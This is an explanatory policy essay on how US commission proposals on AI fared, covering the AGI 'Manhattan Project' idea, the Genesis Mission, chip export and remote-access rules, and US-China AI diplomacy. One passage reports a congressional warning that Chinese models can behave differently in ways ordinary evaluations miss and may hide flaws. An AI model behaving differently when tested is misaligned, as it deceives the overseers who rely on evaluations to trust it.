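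There is no sign that either Joe Biden or Donald Trump set up such a council. Biden relied on existing offices. The Trump administration did produce a version of the strategy that the council was supposed to write, the AI Action Plan of July 2025. OSTP led that work and is responsible for carrying out the plan, according to a hearing document from the House Science Committee (2026).

A president might have good reasons to refuse to create a new council, since it would overlap with the old ones and its chair might have different priorities from the president's. But the commission could still be right about the problem, because an office that normally handles research may struggle to settle an argument between the Pentagon and the Treasury.

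One of the commission's main proposals on talent was to give more green cards to skilled workers, including one to every foreign student who earned an AI doctorate at an accredited American university. It also wanted to make it easier for visa holders to change jobs. In February 2022, the House passed its version of the bill that became the CHIPS and Science Act. It would have exempted many foreigners with science doctorates from the limits on green cards, but negotiators dropped the exemption. They kept the chip funding the commission had sought.

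The Biden administration made some visas easier to get under existing law, for example by clarifying which scientists could qualify for a visa for people of "extraordinary ability". The commission was one of many groups asking for such changes, which universities and technology companies had wanted for years. In September 2025, Trump did nearly the opposite of what the commission had asked for by imposing a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire foreign engineers.

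The AI commission's call for closer vetting of visa applicants had more success than the rest of its immigration advice. Trump had already barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with certain military links in May 2020, and Biden kept the ban.

### Talks with China

The United States and China never established the regular dialogue that the commission proposed. They held only one official meeting on AI under Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. American officials came to discuss the dangers of advanced AI, while Chinese officials also complained about US technology restrictions. The delegations announced no joint projects.

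In December 2024, the United States and China renewed their 1979 science and technology agreement but narrowed it to basic research, excluding critical and emerging technologies such as AI. The commission had wanted to separate from China only in a few sensitive areas, but the new agreement treated AI as one of them.

The commission had more success with its proposal on human control of nuclear weapons. The Biden administration publicly committed to keeping humans in control in its 2022 nuclear policy review, and Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed the principle in Lima in 2024. Russia has not made the commitment. The commission's report may have made little difference, because arms-control experts had also been arguing for such commitments and the commission described human control as existing American policy.

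### Was the Pentagon "AI-ready" by 2025?

No official assessment seems to have declared that the Pentagon met this deadline. One reason is that the commission never set a pass-or-fail test. It listed things to build or change and told Pentagon leaders to set their own performance goals. Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Secure Several AI Commission Recommendations In HASC’s FY ‘22 NDAA* reports that one of the 2021 House amendments also dealt with readiness goals.

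The best official evidence concerns staff. The commission had called the shortage of skilled people the greatest obstacle to being AI-ready. In December 2023, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon had not properly defined its AI workforce and could not fully identify who belonged to it. Without that information, the Pentagon could not know whether it had enough AI experts. The finding does not show that the Pentagon failed on every part of the commission's list, and it had adopted a lot of AI by then.

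In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the military to become an "AI-first" force. This suggests the department's leaders thought much work remained after the deadline.

### Why some proposals did better

The small Pentagon reforms were easy to enact because they cost little, the defense committees could approve them without other committees, and Congress passes the NDAA every year. The chip subsidies cost far more, but they had sponsors in both parties, the chip industry lobbied for them, and they could bring factories to particular states. The export controls needed no new law because the Commerce Department already had the power to impose them.

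The research target depended on Congress finding new money every year, which even the Senate majority leader couldn't secure. The immigration proposals failed, even though green cards are cheap, because immigration is one of the most divisive subjects in American politics and the argument about competing with China didn't change that.

The commission had described its recommendations as "interlocking and mutually reinforcing actions that must be taken together." The government adopted only the ones it favored, and some of them worked against others. Export controls gave Beijing a grievance to bring to the AI talks, and new chip factories need foreign engineers whom the H-1B fee makes more expensive to hire. By May 2025, the emphasis had moved far toward holding China back. That month's budget request proposed an extra $122 million for the office that enforces export controls and a $4.9 billion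 cut to the National Science Foundation.

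## What became of the proposal for an AGI project?

By early December 2026, two years after the China commission asked for a Manhattan Project for AGI, there was no sign that Congress had authorized or funded one. Congress had ordered the Pentagon to set up a committee to plan for AGI, and President Trump had started a science program that he compared to the Manhattan Project. The China commission had turned to quantum computers within a year, and then to data.

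Some headlines made the proposal sound further along than it was. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* credited it to Congress, although no legislator had voted on it. In February 2025, Axios reported that Congress was busy with its budget bill but that work on specific legislation would probably pick up afterwards.

The budget bill, which Trump signed on July 4, 2025, may be the closest Congress came to paying for anything similar. It gave the Energy Department $150 million to prepare the national laboratories' data for AI and to begin work on "self-improving" AI models for science and engineering. An AI that improved itself fast enough could give its owner a decisive lead, but these models were for particular scientific uses. Matching the Manhattan Project's peak share of the economy would take about 800 times as much money every year.

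### A committee to plan for AGI

A Senate bill, S. 2604, would have created an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" in the Pentagon. According to Congress Docket, a website that tracks bills, the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have led it, and its members would have included the deputy heads of the military services. The NDAA for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, included the committee under the vaguer name "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee", but its work still covered AGI. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) described it as a panel on the military implications of AGI and other advanced AI.

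According to Lawfare, the committee must forecast how AI will develop, assess what adversaries are doing, write policies to reduce the risks and plan for systems such as AGI. For example, it might estimate when a Chinese laboratory could have an AI that runs cyberattacks without human help, then decide which tests an American equivalent must pass before a commander can use it. Both tasks would fill gaps in the China commission's proposal, which offered no evidence about China's progress and no safety tests. But the committee has no mandate to build or buy AGI.

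Little is publicly known about the committee's work so far. The act required the secretary of defense to establish it by April 1, 2026, and required the committee to meet every quarter and report to Congress by January 31, 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025). On that schedule, it would have met only three or four times before reporting. Its members also run large parts of the military, so their staff will probably do much of the thinking.

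The act contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI, many of them meant to speed up its use in the military, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold. They considered the steering committee one of the most notable, along with a requirement for a standard way to assess the AI models the Pentagon already uses. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) shows that lawmakers put AI in one of five parts of a title on cyberspace, a place better suited to a new kind of software than to a technology that might decide the balance of power.

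Another provision requires the National Security Agency's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign governments. The China commission had not explained how its program would keep rivals from stealing AGI. Congress leaves the technology with the companies and helps them protect it, whereas the Army moved the atomic bomb's designers to a fenced site.

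Elsewhere in Congress, legislators focused on theft and on cheap Chinese models. In April 2026, the House select committee on China held a hearing called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". Chan testified there that Chinese policymakers were not trying to achieve AGI, contradicting Jacob Helberg's reason for the program. In September, a bill to promote American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones moved forward, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

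Two senators did suggest a large role for the state, but mainly because they feared the technology, whereas the China commission wanted federal money to bring AGI sooner. In September 2025, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill that would have the Energy Department test the most advanced AI systems and give Congress options for preventing or managing superintelligence, possibly including nationalization.

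### The Genesis Mission

On November 24, 2025, Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission. He wrote that America was in a race for technological dominance in AI and needed an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". That wording resembles the China commission's proposal, but it doesn't by itself show that he adopted it.

The rest of the order is about using AI to do science. It directs the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories in one platform, which researchers would use to train models for particular fields and build AI agents that test hypotheses. A materials scientist, for instance, might ask a model for promising battery compounds, have a robotic laboratory make the best twenty, and feed the results back into the model. The order gives the department 60 days to list at least 20 problems to work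 on, in fields such as nuclear fusion and biotechnology, and 270 days to demonstrate the platform on one of them.

The energy secretary runs Genesis, the president's science adviser leads it across the government, and other agencies are supposed to contribute data and computing. The order provided no new money. In December 2025, the department announced about $320 million for AI in science and signed agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Nvidia. Even if the $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers in the 2027 budget request all went to Genesis, that spending as a share of the economy would be about 1 percent of the Manhattan Project's share at its peak.

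| | China commission's proposal, 2024 | Genesis Mission, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | Acquire AGI first | Speed up scientific research with AI |
| Funding | Money for leading AI, cloud and data center companies, amount unstated | Existing budgets, with more to come only if Congress agrees |
| Contracting | Broad authority for multiyear contracts | Research agreements and partnerships under existing law |
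| Priority rating | DX, the highest, for the "artificial intelligence ecosystem" | None |
| Secrecy | Not mentioned | Vetting of users, cybersecurity standards and classification where needed |

The two plans are most alike in contracting, since both would have the government work with the leading AI companies, but Genesis doesn't use the special authority the commissioners wanted. In June and July 2025, the Pentagon also signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Those contracts were for AI tools that the military could use, and $200 million was too little to change any of the four companies' plans for AGI much.

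The difference in goals matters most. The Energy Department said it wanted Genesis to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. That would be a major gain, but people who expected AGI soon would probably aim higher. Garrison Lovely had drawn the same inference about China from its modest targets for its AI industry.

The comparison with the Manhattan Project is also not good evidence that the commission influenced the order. Several of the Energy Department's laboratories, including Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, began as part of the Manhattan Project, as the order mentions, so officials there would have found the comparison natural without the commission. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had been calling AI the next Manhattan Project for months.

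### Did private money make a state project unnecessary?

Perhaps Congress saw no reason to pay for something that companies were already building. On January 21, 2025, two months after the commission's report, Trump stood with the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank at the White House as they announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centers over four years. That would average $125 billion a year, slightly more as a share of the economy than the Manhattan Project at its peak. Companies don't always spend what they announce, but by early 2026 total American investment in computing infrastructure had reached three and a half times the Manhattan Project's peak share.

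The government helped companies build data centers without taking over the work. In July 2025, Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centers, a step Helberg had suggested when he defended the AGI proposal to Reuters. The same month, the Energy Department chose four of its sites where companies could build data centers and power plants. One was Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the government had built a uranium enrichment plant for the Manhattan Project in 1943 and hired companies to run it.

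Private spending is a good explanation for why Congress provided no money, but it doesn't explain what happened to the DX priority rating, which needed no appropriation. There is no sign that the defense secretary gave the rating to AI equipment, even though the building boom made it more useful, because data centers, factories and electric utilities were all waiting for transformers and gas turbines. Officials who thought that the first country to get AGI would dominate the rest might well have given data centers priority, even over some missiles.

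The proposal's vagueness probably hurt it too, because a sympathetic senator would have had to design the program before asking colleagues to vote for it. Private spending doesn't give the government everything the commissioners might have wanted, since several companies do similar work in parallel, they answer to investors, and Washington doesn't own what they make. But if the aim was only for Americans to get AGI before the Chinese, most legislators could reasonably have concluded that the companies were doing well enough.

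Nor did Washington pool scarce chips in one laboratory, which would have been the clearest sign of a state race to AGI.

### The next race was for quantum computers

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) has 28 recommendations, down from 32 the year before, and again highlights ten. None of the ten repeats the commission's earlier request for an AGI project or mentions AGI, at least in public. Neither do the other recommendations from the chapter on manufacturing and innovation. The commissioners ranked a single agency for export controls and sanctions first because they thought China was evading both.

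The details of the second recommendation are in a classified annex, and the public text gives only its subject, "U.S.-China advanced technology competition." It could be about AGI, so the commissioners may not have dropped the idea entirely. If they renewed it there, they gave up the public pressure on Congress that the 2024 version had created.

In public, quantum computing took AGI's place as the main proposal. The commissioners wanted a national goal called "Quantum First", under which the United States would gain an advantage in quantum computing for cryptography, drug discovery and materials science by 2030. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) led with this goal, as most coverage had led with AGI a year earlier. The commissioners had previously put AI at the top of their list, but now mentioned it in parentheses, writing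 that whoever leads in "quantum (and artificial intelligence)" would gain an advantage in intelligence and targeting that would probably persist.

The commissioners made a better case for the quantum program than they had for the AGI one. They gave a date, proposed a software institute and explained the harm that losing could cause. Much of the internet relies on public key cryptography, which a powerful enough quantum computer could break, so the first country to build one might be able to read its rivals' messages. The commissioners also visited companies and universities in southern California to learn about the technology.

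The commission was open about how little it knew of China's efforts. For the purposes of the recommendation, it "presumes that China is actively racing" to build a code-breaking quantum computer and is probably hiding its most advanced work. This is more honest than Helberg's flat statement about AGI. But, like Michael Kuiken's advice to assume that China could surprise America at any time, it makes the absence of evidence look like evidence of concealment.

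In 2025, the commissioners also made a stronger claim about losing, writing that in quantum computing "first-mover advantage could yield irreversible strategic consequences". In 2024, they had not said that second place in AGI would be permanent. The quantum claim is partly true, because if China copies an encrypted American message today and decrypts it with a quantum computer in 2031, nobody can make it secret again. But Americans can protect future messages by switching to encryption designed to resist quantum computers, which the commissioners included in their proposal. Switching doesn't require owning a quantum computer, so a country that did it in time could come second without disaster.

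The report contains similar language about robots. The commissioners warned that without "immediate and decisive action", the United States would lose a strategic advantage in autonomous systems "that may prove impossible to recover". They didn't explain why the loss might be permanent. An army that falls behind in drones can buy or copy better ones, as both sides in Ukraine have done. The commissioners proposed a task force to coordinate many departments and report within 180 days. Many of the measures are sensible, including retraining workers and checking Chinese robots in critical infrastructure for security flaws. But governments respond to ordinary industrial problems in the same way, so the commissioners seem to have adopted the language of a decisive race without fully believing in it.

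Kuiken and another commissioner, Leland Miller, discussed the 2025 report on the ChinaTalk podcast episode *The China Commission's Report*. They spent much of the conversation on export controls, sanctions and supply chains. Kuiken recalled thinking "Oh my God, we didn't go big enough" about an earlier proposal to strengthen the Commerce Department's export controls. Miller said that staff commonly tell commissioners when the evidence doesn't support a claim, but if staff objected to the AGI proposal in 2024, the commissioners made it anyway.

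### Then it was data

In 2026, Randall Schriver became the commission's chair, and Kuiken, who had thought of the AGI program, became its vice chair. According to Guancha (2026), a nationalist Chinese news site, Kuiken told Reuters in August that the commission's most important recommendation was a national data strategy, including a study of how the government could treat data as an economic asset.

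The commissioners had prepared this case more thoroughly than the one for AGI. In April the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission held a hearing, recorded in *Taking a Bigger Byte* (2026), where the witnesses included Edward You, a former FBI supervisor. In August it published a long staff paper, *How China Is Turning Data into Capital* (2026). Kuiken led a delegation to China in late July, the commission's first visit in seven years, and complained that it couldn't get many of the meetings it wanted. Denis Simon, who studies Chinese technology, said Beijing regarded the commission as a participant in policy rather than a neutral fact-finder, and saw little to gain from letting executives talk to it candidly.

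The argument is that American companies have used up most of the open internet to train their language models, and that the remaining data largely can't be collected by copying websites. It includes readings from factory sensors, hospital records and recordings of robots at work. China has more factories and industrial robots than any other country, and its government is organizing the data. In 2020 it declared data a factor of production, alongside land, labor and capital. Since then it has pushed local governments to put data to commercial use, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *The People’s Republic of Data* (2026), and Chinese companies list their private datasets for sale on exchanges in cities such as Shanghai and Shenzhen. The commission's view is that all this could put China ahead of the United States, as Chen reported in *US advisory body says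 China’s data dominance gives it AI advantage* (2026).

*Two Loops* (2026), a March working paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, explains how the advantage might grow. Chinese companies give away capable models, so factories can afford to use them. The factories produce data from the physical world, and developers use it to make better models and robots, which more factories then adopt. The paper defines AGI, but its main argument implies that China could take the lead in AI without winning a race to AGI. According to the paper, American models could keep the best test scores while Chinese companies held an advantage they couldn't easily lose.

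This resembles the loop between users and data that the AI commission described for online platforms in its January 2021 draft, but it is more convincing for factories and robots, because ten thousand welding robots might produce useful data on how to weld a car door, while a search engine's users produce little. Still, the loop may not work as well as the paper suggests, since data from welding car doors may do little for a robot that folds laundry or loads a ship. Robots can also practice in simulations, which cost less than factories. The two halves of China's strategy are also in tension. Americans can download any models that Chinese companies train on their industrial data and publish, but if the companies stop publishing to keep their advantage, they lose much of the influence that free models have brought them.

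The China commission published its latest report on November 18, 2026, with 30 recommendations, according to Radio Free Asia (2026), a news service funded by the US government. The service's summary does not mention AGI. The commissioners proposed an "American data initiative" to coordinate how the federal government manages data and to recognize data as an asset. They also wanted data brokers to get people's consent before selling or sharing their personal information. Under the proposal, brokers could not transfer sensitive information to anyone under the jurisdiction of China or another foreign adversary, even with consent.

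These proposals have conflicting effects. A consent rule would protect Americans from Chinese spies and American advertisers, but it would leave American companies less data to train on. China's government has fewer worries about privacy. The commissioners evidently thought keeping personal data safe was worth some losses. It is hard to imagine such a concession in the AGI proposal of 2024.

### Tests for Chinese models

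The commissioners made no recommendations about open-weight models in 2024, though they complained that the government had no policy on them. By 2026, they had proposed requiring organizations to get an independent security assessment and an expiring permit before using Chinese open-weight models for certain sensitive purposes, including critical infrastructure, national security and work with sensitive personal data. They also wanted developers to disclose more about where their models come from.

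Under such a rule, a city water company that used Alibaba's Qwen to schedule its pumps might have to get the model tested and renew the permit when it expired, but a bakery could keep using the same model to write advertisements. That seems a sensible way to divide the risks, and much less costly than a general ban.

Enforcement would be harder. Companies often rename the Chinese models they adapt, so the water company might buy scheduling software without knowing that it contained Qwen. Disclosure therefore matters. In their report two days after the commission's, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China likewise made "Know What Is Running" one of the five headings of their recommendations. They also warned that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. A model that passed its assessment could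 still have a hidden flaw, but someone would at least have to look again when its permit expired.

The commissioners had asked for no tests of an American AGI, and now they wanted tests of Chinese models that were far less capable. One reason for the difference is that a foreign government could deliberately tamper with a Chinese model. But models from either country can cause accidents, and a water company would also want to know whether an American model might shut off its pumps by mistake.

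### Conditions on chip sales

The commissioners also changed their minds about chips. In 2024 they described how Chinese companies got around export controls by renting computing power from cloud services abroad. In 2025 they proposed to make renting the only legal way for Chinese customers to use certain advanced chips. The American provider would have to identify its customers and report suspicious use. It could also cut off their access, which a company can't do once it has sold the chips. But a Chinese developer could rent chips for three months, train a model, and keep the model after losing access.

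In 2026 the commissioners proposed requiring anyone who exports advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sale would not take manufacturing capacity the United States needed. The requirement would cover capacity for advanced silicon wafers, high-bandwidth memory and the packaging that joins them. The Commerce Department had put a similar condition on sales of one Nvidia chip that January, and the commissioners wanted to put theirs in the Export Control Reform Act, where a later administration could not easily remove it.

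This condition would do some of what the DX rating was supposed to do, by putting American buyers ahead of others when parts are scarce. It might work better, because the DX rating has little force at a factory in Taiwan, while a rule on exporters would bind Nvidia wherever it has its chips made.

It is hard to decide when a sale takes capacity from Americans. When factories are fully booked, almost any chip made for a Chinese customer uses a wafer that an American customer would have bought, so an honest exporter could rarely sign the certificate. If there is spare capacity, the exporter could sign it for nearly every sale, however much the chips would help China's most advanced AI developers. The rule would therefore be strictest during shortages, whether or not Chinese progress was most dangerous then.

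## Do officials believe that losing the race would be irreversible?

By 2026, the China commission was proposing conditions on the sale of advanced AI chips to China rather than a ban. Someone who expected the first country with AGI to dominate the other permanently would be unlikely to support selling chips to a rival. The commissioners may never have expected such dominance, since they had not claimed it even when they asked for a Manhattan Project.

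Two administrations have told Americans that they must lead in AI or win at it. An official who wants a lead will trade some of it for other things, such as export revenue or calmer relations with Beijing, while one who thinks second place means permanent defeat will trade very little of it. What officials have given up to stay ahead, and what they have refused to give up, therefore shows which view they hold.

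### What four policy documents claim

The table compares four documents from the Biden and Trump administrations. None of them claims that a country coming second in AI could never recover.

| Document | Main claim | Documented link to a commission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jake Sullivan's speech, September 2022 | The United States needs the largest possible lead in basic technologies such as chips | He gave it at an event held by SCSP, the AI commission's successor |
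| Chip export controls, October 2022 | China could use advanced chips for weapons, military planning and repression | Indirect, through commission members and staff who joined the White House |
| National Security Memorandum on AI, October 2024 | The United States has a lead and could lose it | None known |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | The United States is in a race for global dominance and must win | None known |

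Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, was referring to advanced logic and memory chips when he called for "as large of a lead as possible" in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). He listed AI as one of several computing technologies that mattered, and he considered biotechnology and clean energy equally important. He mentioned the Manhattan Project only to boast that the CHIPS Act was a larger investment.

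A large lead is most useful to someone who thinks rivals can catch up. If the first country to arrive won permanently, a one-month lead would be as good as a five-year lead, although aiming for a bigger lead would make arriving first more likely. Sullivan's account of history also suggests he thought leads could be lost. Sullivan (2021) recalled in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, a July 2021 speech at the AI commission's technology summit, that America had more than 35 percent of the world's chip manufacturing capacity in 1990. At the end of that decade, he said, the two biggest makers of telecom equipment were Lucent, an American company, and Nortel, a Canadian one. Despite their lead, neither survives as an independent company.

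After leaving office, Sullivan wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that American policy had long rested on the assumption that the country's lead over China was durable, "perhaps even self-sustaining". That assumption resembles the AI commission's claim that advances in AI build on themselves and favor whoever moves first. He also wrote that Washington needed "a clear definition of success" to prevail. The AI commission had never defined victory, and apparently the administration he served in hadn't either.

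SCSP, which hosted Sullivan in 2022, described losing in much darker terms than he did. It had just published a report that said defeat by China was plausible and would transform Americans' daily lives. Sullivan congratulated SCSP on the report but did not repeat the warning in his speech. The report described a United States with a smaller industrial base, a worse geopolitical position and a reduced military advantage. That would be a serious defeat, but a country in that position could still compete.

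Three weeks after the speech, on October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department issued the first broad controls on advanced chips for China. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the department that licenses sensitive exports, later tightened them in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). In *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules*, the bureau said the controls were meant to restrict China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to make them. Officials justified the original controls by the danger that China would use the chips to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and abuse human rights. These reasons would also apply to a hostile country that was 20 years behind, so the controls don't show whether the officials believed in a decisive race, or in any race.

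The National Security Memorandum told military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to protect American AI companies from foreign spies. Sullivan (2024) presented it in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Artificial Intelligence* at the National Defense University on October 24, 2024. Biden had ordered the memorandum a year earlier, and it came out almost four weeks before the China commission's report, so the commission's AGI proposal can't have prompted it. The memorandum warns that the government could lose ground to its competitors if it moves too slowly, and that giving up the country's technological edge would greatly harm national security. But the administration was willing to accept some delay. The memorandum also calls for safety tests of the most advanced models, and an accompanying framework bars agencies from using AI to take humans out of decisions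 to launch nuclear weapons.

The Trump administration used the strongest language in its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*. The plan opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI and must win it, just as it won the space race. The AI commission had written in 2021 that the race for AI supremacy was not like the race to the moon. The space race comparison suggests a finish line, but the Soviet Union remained a superpower for two decades after it lost the moon race.

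The plan's measures also suit a contest for customers better than a contest for AGI. The administration wanted to export whole packages of American chips, models and software to friendly countries, so that the world would build on American technology. It encouraged companies to publish open-weight models, which China's developers can download too. A government that expected the best model to decide the balance of power would have a strong reason to keep that model secret.

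Individual officials have sometimes gone further. Vice President JD Vance expressed a fear of permanent loss in a May 2025 interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, when he asked whether a pause in American AI development would leave Americans "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control. But he was explaining why he doubted that the United States should pause, and that argument is easier to make if the danger from China is greater. Seven months later, the Trump administration announced that it would let China buy better AI chips.

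### The rule on remote access

The best evidence that officials fear a permanent loss is a rule the Commerce Department issued in November 2026. Chinese companies already needed a license to buy the most advanced American AI chips, even through a subsidiary abroad. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that the department confirmed this in guidance on May 31. However, Chinese companies could rent computing power from someone else's data center in a country such as Malaysia, a loophole the China commission had described in 2024.

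The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters of advanced AI chips to get a license if they know that the chips will go to a data center that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement also applies when a data center takes on such a customer after buying the chips. Data centers that already have these customers must get a license within 90 days or face future export restrictions.

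The limit is low. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That equals about 760 Nvidia H100s, or less than 1 percent of the computing power at Huawei's Horinger site. A data center in Norway could rent 500 H100s to a Chinese startup without a license but would need one to rent out 1,000. Data centers that operate as one system count as one, so an owner can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between two connected buildings.

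The rule burdens countries that Washington wants as partners. Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license for advanced chips, though sales to subsidiaries of American companies are exempt if the exporter reports them. The Commerce Department threatened penalties, including import restrictions, against countries that tolerate evasion.

The timing increased what the United States stood to lose from the rule, and officials who cared only about trade would have waited a week. The department released the rule days before Trump arrived in Shenzhen on November 18 for his third summit of the year with Xi Jinping. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was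 also about to expire, and American factories need these minerals for chips and weapons.

However, the bureau's stated reasons for the rule don't depend on the race being decisive. The bureau wrote that companies could use the computing power to train AI to develop weapons, conduct cyber-espionage, steal algorithms and spread disinformation. It promised to consider applications case by case, so it could approve some. It also exempted systems that recommend videos or products, so Chinese companies can keep renting chips for them.

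The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is confident in tone. It calls the United States "the global leader" and promises to promote American technology around the world for legitimate business. It also says, unusually, that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the Commerce Department to issue it.

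The timing has another explanation. Earlier that month, leaks had linked Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, to an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying Chinese customers with American computing power. Dille (2026) reported in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* that the rule was the first policy response to that scandal. Officials who had wanted the rule for strategic reasons may have used the scandal to get it through. Others may have supported it to look tough after an embarrassment. Nobody outside the government can tell how much each motive mattered.

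### "Super intelligence" as an official word

The November rule refers to chips for "Super Intelligence" throughout, but according to a footnote, Executive Order 14434 requires that term in place of "artificial intelligence". The wording therefore doesn't settle what officials believe.

Trump signed that order on September 29, 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes it as replacing the term "AI" with "super intelligence." *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that three days before the signing, at the end of a summit in Washington, the White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to use the new term.

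Researchers generally use "superintelligence" to mean AI far beyond human ability. In American official documents since September, it can also mean a program that sorts mail. Searching those documents for "super intelligence" to see whether the government expected a decisive race would therefore return hundreds of misleading results. Officials will also need a different term if they come to believe that a system beyond human ability is close.

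### Other costly controls

In June 2026, the Commerce Department required licenses before certain advanced AI models could go to foreigners, but authorized their release to specific trusted partners. This fits a belief in very high stakes better than the November rule does. The requirement covered every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose, so a Danish hospital that was not a trusted partner would need the same permission as a Chinese military laboratory. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called this breadth unprecedented.

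American companies stood to lose foreign customers, and the department soon faced legal action. Mayer Brown nonetheless thought the government had a factual basis for its concern about foreign military intelligence services, because of the models' reported offensive capabilities. A model that can break into computer networks is dangerous in the hands of any spy agency, even one whose country is far behind in AI. The department accepted serious consequences to keep such models from rivals, and it would have had reason to do so even if it expected those rivals to develop their own the following year.

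In its last days, the Biden administration issued an equally broad rule on chips, the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted most of the world into tiers and limited how many advanced chips each could buy. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally repealed most of it. The Trump administration evidently thought that selling chips to friendly countries was worth some risk of China getting them.

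### Selling chips to China

Allowing chip sales to China is harder to reconcile with a belief that losing the race would be irreversible. On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 and similar chips to approved Chinese customers, and the policy took effect on January 15, 2026, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). The H200 was not Nvidia's best chip, but it was much better than those Nvidia could previously sell there. The chips must first enter the United States for laboratory testing, and the government collects a 25 percent tariff on them when they arrive.

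The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that the bureau would deny licenses for sales to China with case-by-case review. It capped those sales at half the volume sold to American customers. The bureau justified the change as a way to maintain America's technological superiority, the same goal that officials had given for refusing the sales.

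The case for chip sales has some merit. Supporters argue that Chinese companies will keep using Nvidia's chips and software if they can get them, leaving Huawei with fewer customers and less money to improve its own. They conclude that selling chips today keeps China dependent for longer.

The argument for selling H200s to China depends on when AI would become decisive. If that will take 15 years, keeping Huawei weak might matter more than the help Chinese AI developers get from the chips. If it will take two, every H200 in a Chinese data center will matter more than Huawei's market share in the 2030s, which will be irrelevant by then. Someone who believes in a decisive race could therefore support the sales if they thought the outcome was a long way off, but not easily if they thought it was about to be decided.

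The 25 percent tariff fits the same pattern. It could reasonably compensate for losing some advantage, but it would be far too little to compensate for permanent defeat. The United States would not have allowed enriched uranium to be sold to Germany in 1944, even if the Treasury had received a quarter of the proceeds.

The resulting combination of policies is strange. At the end of November 2026, a Chinese company could apply to buy H200s and keep them in Beijing, while a data center in Singapore needed a license to rent large numbers of chips to the same company. The China commission had recognized in 2025 that rented chips are easier to control than sold ones, so officials who shared a settled view of the danger would probably have restricted sales first.

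### Bargaining with Beijing

In the same month, the department also kept an existing control suspended. In September 2025, it had extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates, because a listed company could otherwise buy through an unlisted subsidiary. It suspended this rule that November for a year. On November 9, 2026, a week before the department released the remote access rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to January 10, 2027.

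January 10 is also the deadline for extending the trade truce between the two countries, according to China Money Network. The bureau did not explain the date in its notice, but the rule has most likely become part of the bargaining. The blacklisted companies include some of China's most important chip and AI firms. Officials who suspend a control to secure a truce must think the United States can safely do without it for a while.

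The two presidents have also agreed on measures that assume both countries will have powerful AI for a long time. In September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces, CBS News reported. After the November summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement is much broader than the 2024 commitment on nuclear weapons, but it is also vaguer, because a human who has two seconds to approve a target would count as "involved".

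These agreements are weaker evidence than the chip sales because they required little sacrifice. They would also appeal to someone who feared a decisive race, since a country close to winning would want to avoid an accidental war. The friendliness also had limits. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the summit did not settle the disputes over AI chips and export controls.

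### The argument over enforcement

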